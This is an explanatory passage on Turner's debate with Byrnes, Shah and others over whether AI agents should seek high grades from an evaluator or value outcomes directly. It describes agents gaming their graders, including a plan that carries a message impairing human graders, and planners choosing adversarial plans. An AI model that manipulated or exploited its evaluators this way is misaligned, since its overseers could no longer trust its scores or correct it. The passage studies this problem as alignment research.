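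Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose child misbehaves at school. She can make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, both versions behave well. But the mother is attracted to the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans higher if they involve the teacher. The child who cares about ratings works this out and spends less time studying and more time near the gym. A much cleverer version of this child would look for whatever sequence of words or gestures produced the highest rating, whether or not it had anything to do with school.

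Turner objects to building an agent that, once trained, still aims for a high grade. He doesn't object to using a grader during training to decide which behaviour to reinforce. The objection doesn't depend on tampering, and applies even if the grader is a function inside the agent that no action can alter.

Turner raises a related objection to searching over all possible plans. With $b$ possible actions at each of $H$ steps, there are $b^H$ plans. Four actions give about a million plans over 10 steps and about 1.1 trillion over 20. If one plan in a billion gets an undeserved high score from the grader, there is probably no such plan among the 10-step plans, but there are about 1,100 among the 20-step plans.

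How much harm follows depends on more than the number of plans. If the errors are independent and normal, the bound $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on the largest error rises only from 5.3 to 7.4 standard deviations between the two horizons. Turner's conclusion therefore requires some plans to have far larger errors. Turner's essays give examples, such as a plan containing a message that impairs the human graders and makes them return a huge number. The search also has to reach these plans. A planner that drew 9,000 of the 1.1 trillion plans at random would almost certainly miss all 1,100, but one that follows rising scores might find some.

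Turner doubts that a simpler goal would help, because a strong enough actor could fool a grader that scores flower planting just as it could fool one that scores human values. A cleverer grader does not solve the problem either. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, but not if the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent confident that nobody will train a secure one even if it is somewhat more intelligent than the actor. Turner expects that many bad plans would still tie with good ones at the maximum if grades were limited to between 0 and 1. Turner also objects that a quantilizer needs a trusted distribution that nobody has specified, and that the honest reporter sought in *Eliciting latent knowledge* would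 be unsafe as a target for unlimited search.

### An agent that values the outcome

Turner proposes training an agent to value diamonds themselves. Turner describes a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions, such as a tendency to change a plan when the change would produce more diamonds. The agent still predicts what plans will do and compares them, but it does not aim for a high evaluation.

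Such an agent would also choose what to think about. If it predicts that a line of search will lead it to overrate a plan and make fewer diamonds, it has a reason to search elsewhere. It can still overrate a plan by accident, but it has no reason to look for plans that it overrates. Its designers would then not have to make its judgment reliable for every possible plan.

A short program in one of Turner's essays roughly illustrates how the agent plans. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five modifications, and adopts the first that it expects to yield more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no improvement. To teach the agent to value diamonds, Turner suggests taking a pretrained network and rewarding it whenever it collects them. The trainers would only have to give correct rewards in situations that actually arise, not for every plan the agent could imagine.

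### Replies from Byrnes and Shah

Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, argued that building an agent that values diamonds, instead of one that seeks high grades, only hides the conflict. A grade-seeking agent may exploit differences between the grader's understanding of diamonds and the programmer's. An agent that values diamonds acts on its own understanding, which may differ from the programmer's just as much. It would then see an ingenious way to make diamonds where the programmer saw an exploit. Byrnes also thought that Turner's objections applied mainly to simple graders that never change. A grader that compared each plan with a billion patterns could lose a few of them and still work.

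Shah argued that any useful AI has to carry out plans that were strongly selected, and that either design can produce bad results if the selection is for slightly the wrong thing. A grade-seeking agent may trick its evaluator, and an agent with instilled values may have the wrong values. In Shah's view, Turner examined only the first risk. As an example of the second, the mother might end up with a child who values challenging work, takes ever harder courses and gets ever worse grades.

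The same can happen in diamond training. If the agent holds a picture of diamonds in front of the camera and the trainers mistakenly reward it, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds. To prevent this, the trainers need to evaluate its plans accurately, which is also what a robust grader has to do. Shah therefore suspects that a solution to either problem would largely solve the other. An evaluator could also inspect the reasoning that produced a plan.

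Charles Foster defended Turner by arguing that a grade-seeking design has more requirements. It needs both a grader that the actor cannot exploit and an actor that pursues the grades, while the other design needs only an actor that pursues diamonds. Shah answered that the size of a discrepancy matters more than the number of discrepancies, and that a flawed grader is good enough if the particular agent it grades cannot exploit its flaws.

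Shah also sees an advantage in grades because people don't have to decide in advance what they want. If they are unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better, they can give the top grade to a plan that helps them find out.

Others objected that designers may have to build agents that plan against a learned evaluation when there is no behaviour to imitate and no true reward to learn from. Wei Dai, another participant, added that an agent that searches less thoroughly would lose to an equally equipped competitor that searches more.

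### Turner's answers

Turner argued that Wei Dai's argument was instead a reason not to search every plan. Such a search wastes computation, first on plans that no sensible agent would consider and then on making the evaluation resist them. Turner added that people usually compare only a few plans, most of them reasonable because of their experience. Wei Dai replied that people nevertheless join cults and adopt destructive ideologies, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner conceded possibly underestimating how common dangerous ideas are, but did not accept this as a defence of unlimited search.

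Turner replied to Shah that values tolerate errors that a grader does not. A liking for sweets consists of many small tendencies, and a person who loses one of them still likes sweets. But a single badly overrated plan can be enough to make a grader fail, because an unlimited search will choose that plan. Shah accepted that a missing tendency might do no harm, but thought an extra one was dangerous. An agent that also had a preference for pictures of diamonds, for example, would pursue them with all its ability.

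Shah also pointed out that Turner's program looks like an ordinary planner searching for a high predicted number of diamonds. Turner replied that the two designs would propose different plans, because an agent rewarded for making diamonds learns to propose ways of making them, while one rewarded for high grades learns to propose ways of influencing the grader. Shah responded that the comparison then depends on how training goes, which Turner's argument had not covered.

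Turner summarised how hard the two of them probably considered each step:

| Step | Agent that seeks grades | Agent that values the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Building the intended design | Turner: very, very hard; Shah: hard | Turner: moderate to hard; Shah: hard |
| Getting good results from it | Turner: extremely hard; Shah: very hard | Turner: hard; Shah: hard |

The entries for Shah are Turner's guesses. If they are right, the two differ mostly about how much harder the grade-seeking design is.

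Discussion resolved some of the disagreement. After talking with Byrnes, Turner blamed unclear writing and narrowed the claim to agents whose main or only aim is to maximise the grader's output. This excludes, for example, a person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun. Foster agreed with Shah that it isn't obvious which design is better, but still found instilling values more promising. Shah leaned towards using grades for tasks where people have not yet worked out what they want.

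### What experiments could test

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Byrnes distinguishes an agent that uses a grader to choose plans from one whose world model represents the grader and whose goal is a high grade within that representation. Turner did not object to the first kind. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested are of that kind, because their world models do not represent the cost function. Yet some of them often chose adversarial plans. An agent can therefore exploit a model's errors without having high grades as its goal, so Turner's objection to unlimited search applies better to these planners than the objection about motives.

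Replacing the grader after training is a practical way to test whether an agent depends on it. A decision-time planner changes its behaviour at the next decision, while a trained policy behaves as before until it is retrained. By this test, the robot policies trained against Robometer did not seek grades when they acted, but training had still made them open the wrong drawer more often. This supports Shah's point that flawed evaluation during training can teach the wrong behaviour. It does not directly test Turner's proposal, because those policies did not predict consequences or decide what to think about.

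Whether graders can become robust enough is an empirical question. The answer may vary with the task, as the measured adversarial rates did, and with the strength of the search. It would support Turner's position if every improved grader failed again under a stronger search, as happened to some extent when CEM searched for longer with the round-trip check. It would support Shah's if graders and planners improved together and the true reward kept rising.

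Testing Turner's claim that an agent would steer away from its own errors requires a different experiment. Planners such as PlaNet's run a fixed number of search rounds, so they cannot decide to stop. Researchers could train an agent to choose how long and where to search, rewarding it only for real outcomes. It would support Turner's claim if the agent learned to avoid regions where its model is unreliable without being penalised for entering them, and count against the claim if the agent chose adversarial plans as often as a fixed planner with the same computing time.

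The most direct comparison would use the same flawed reward model in two agents that plan equally well. The first would consult the reward model at every decision. The second would use it only in training and then plan according to what it had learned to value. Researchers would make the reward model gradually worse and measure the true reward each agent earned. Shah's argument suggests that true reward would fall at similar rates for both agents. Turner's suggests that it would fall more slowly for the second, especially when both agents searched for longer.

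Such results would still be weak evidence about Turner's 95 per cent, which is a judgment about actors intelligent enough to study their graders. A CEM planner that fails to move a cube is a much weaker agent. The argument about harm on the first attempt is also hard to test directly, because a safe experiment can only allow mistakes that people can undo.
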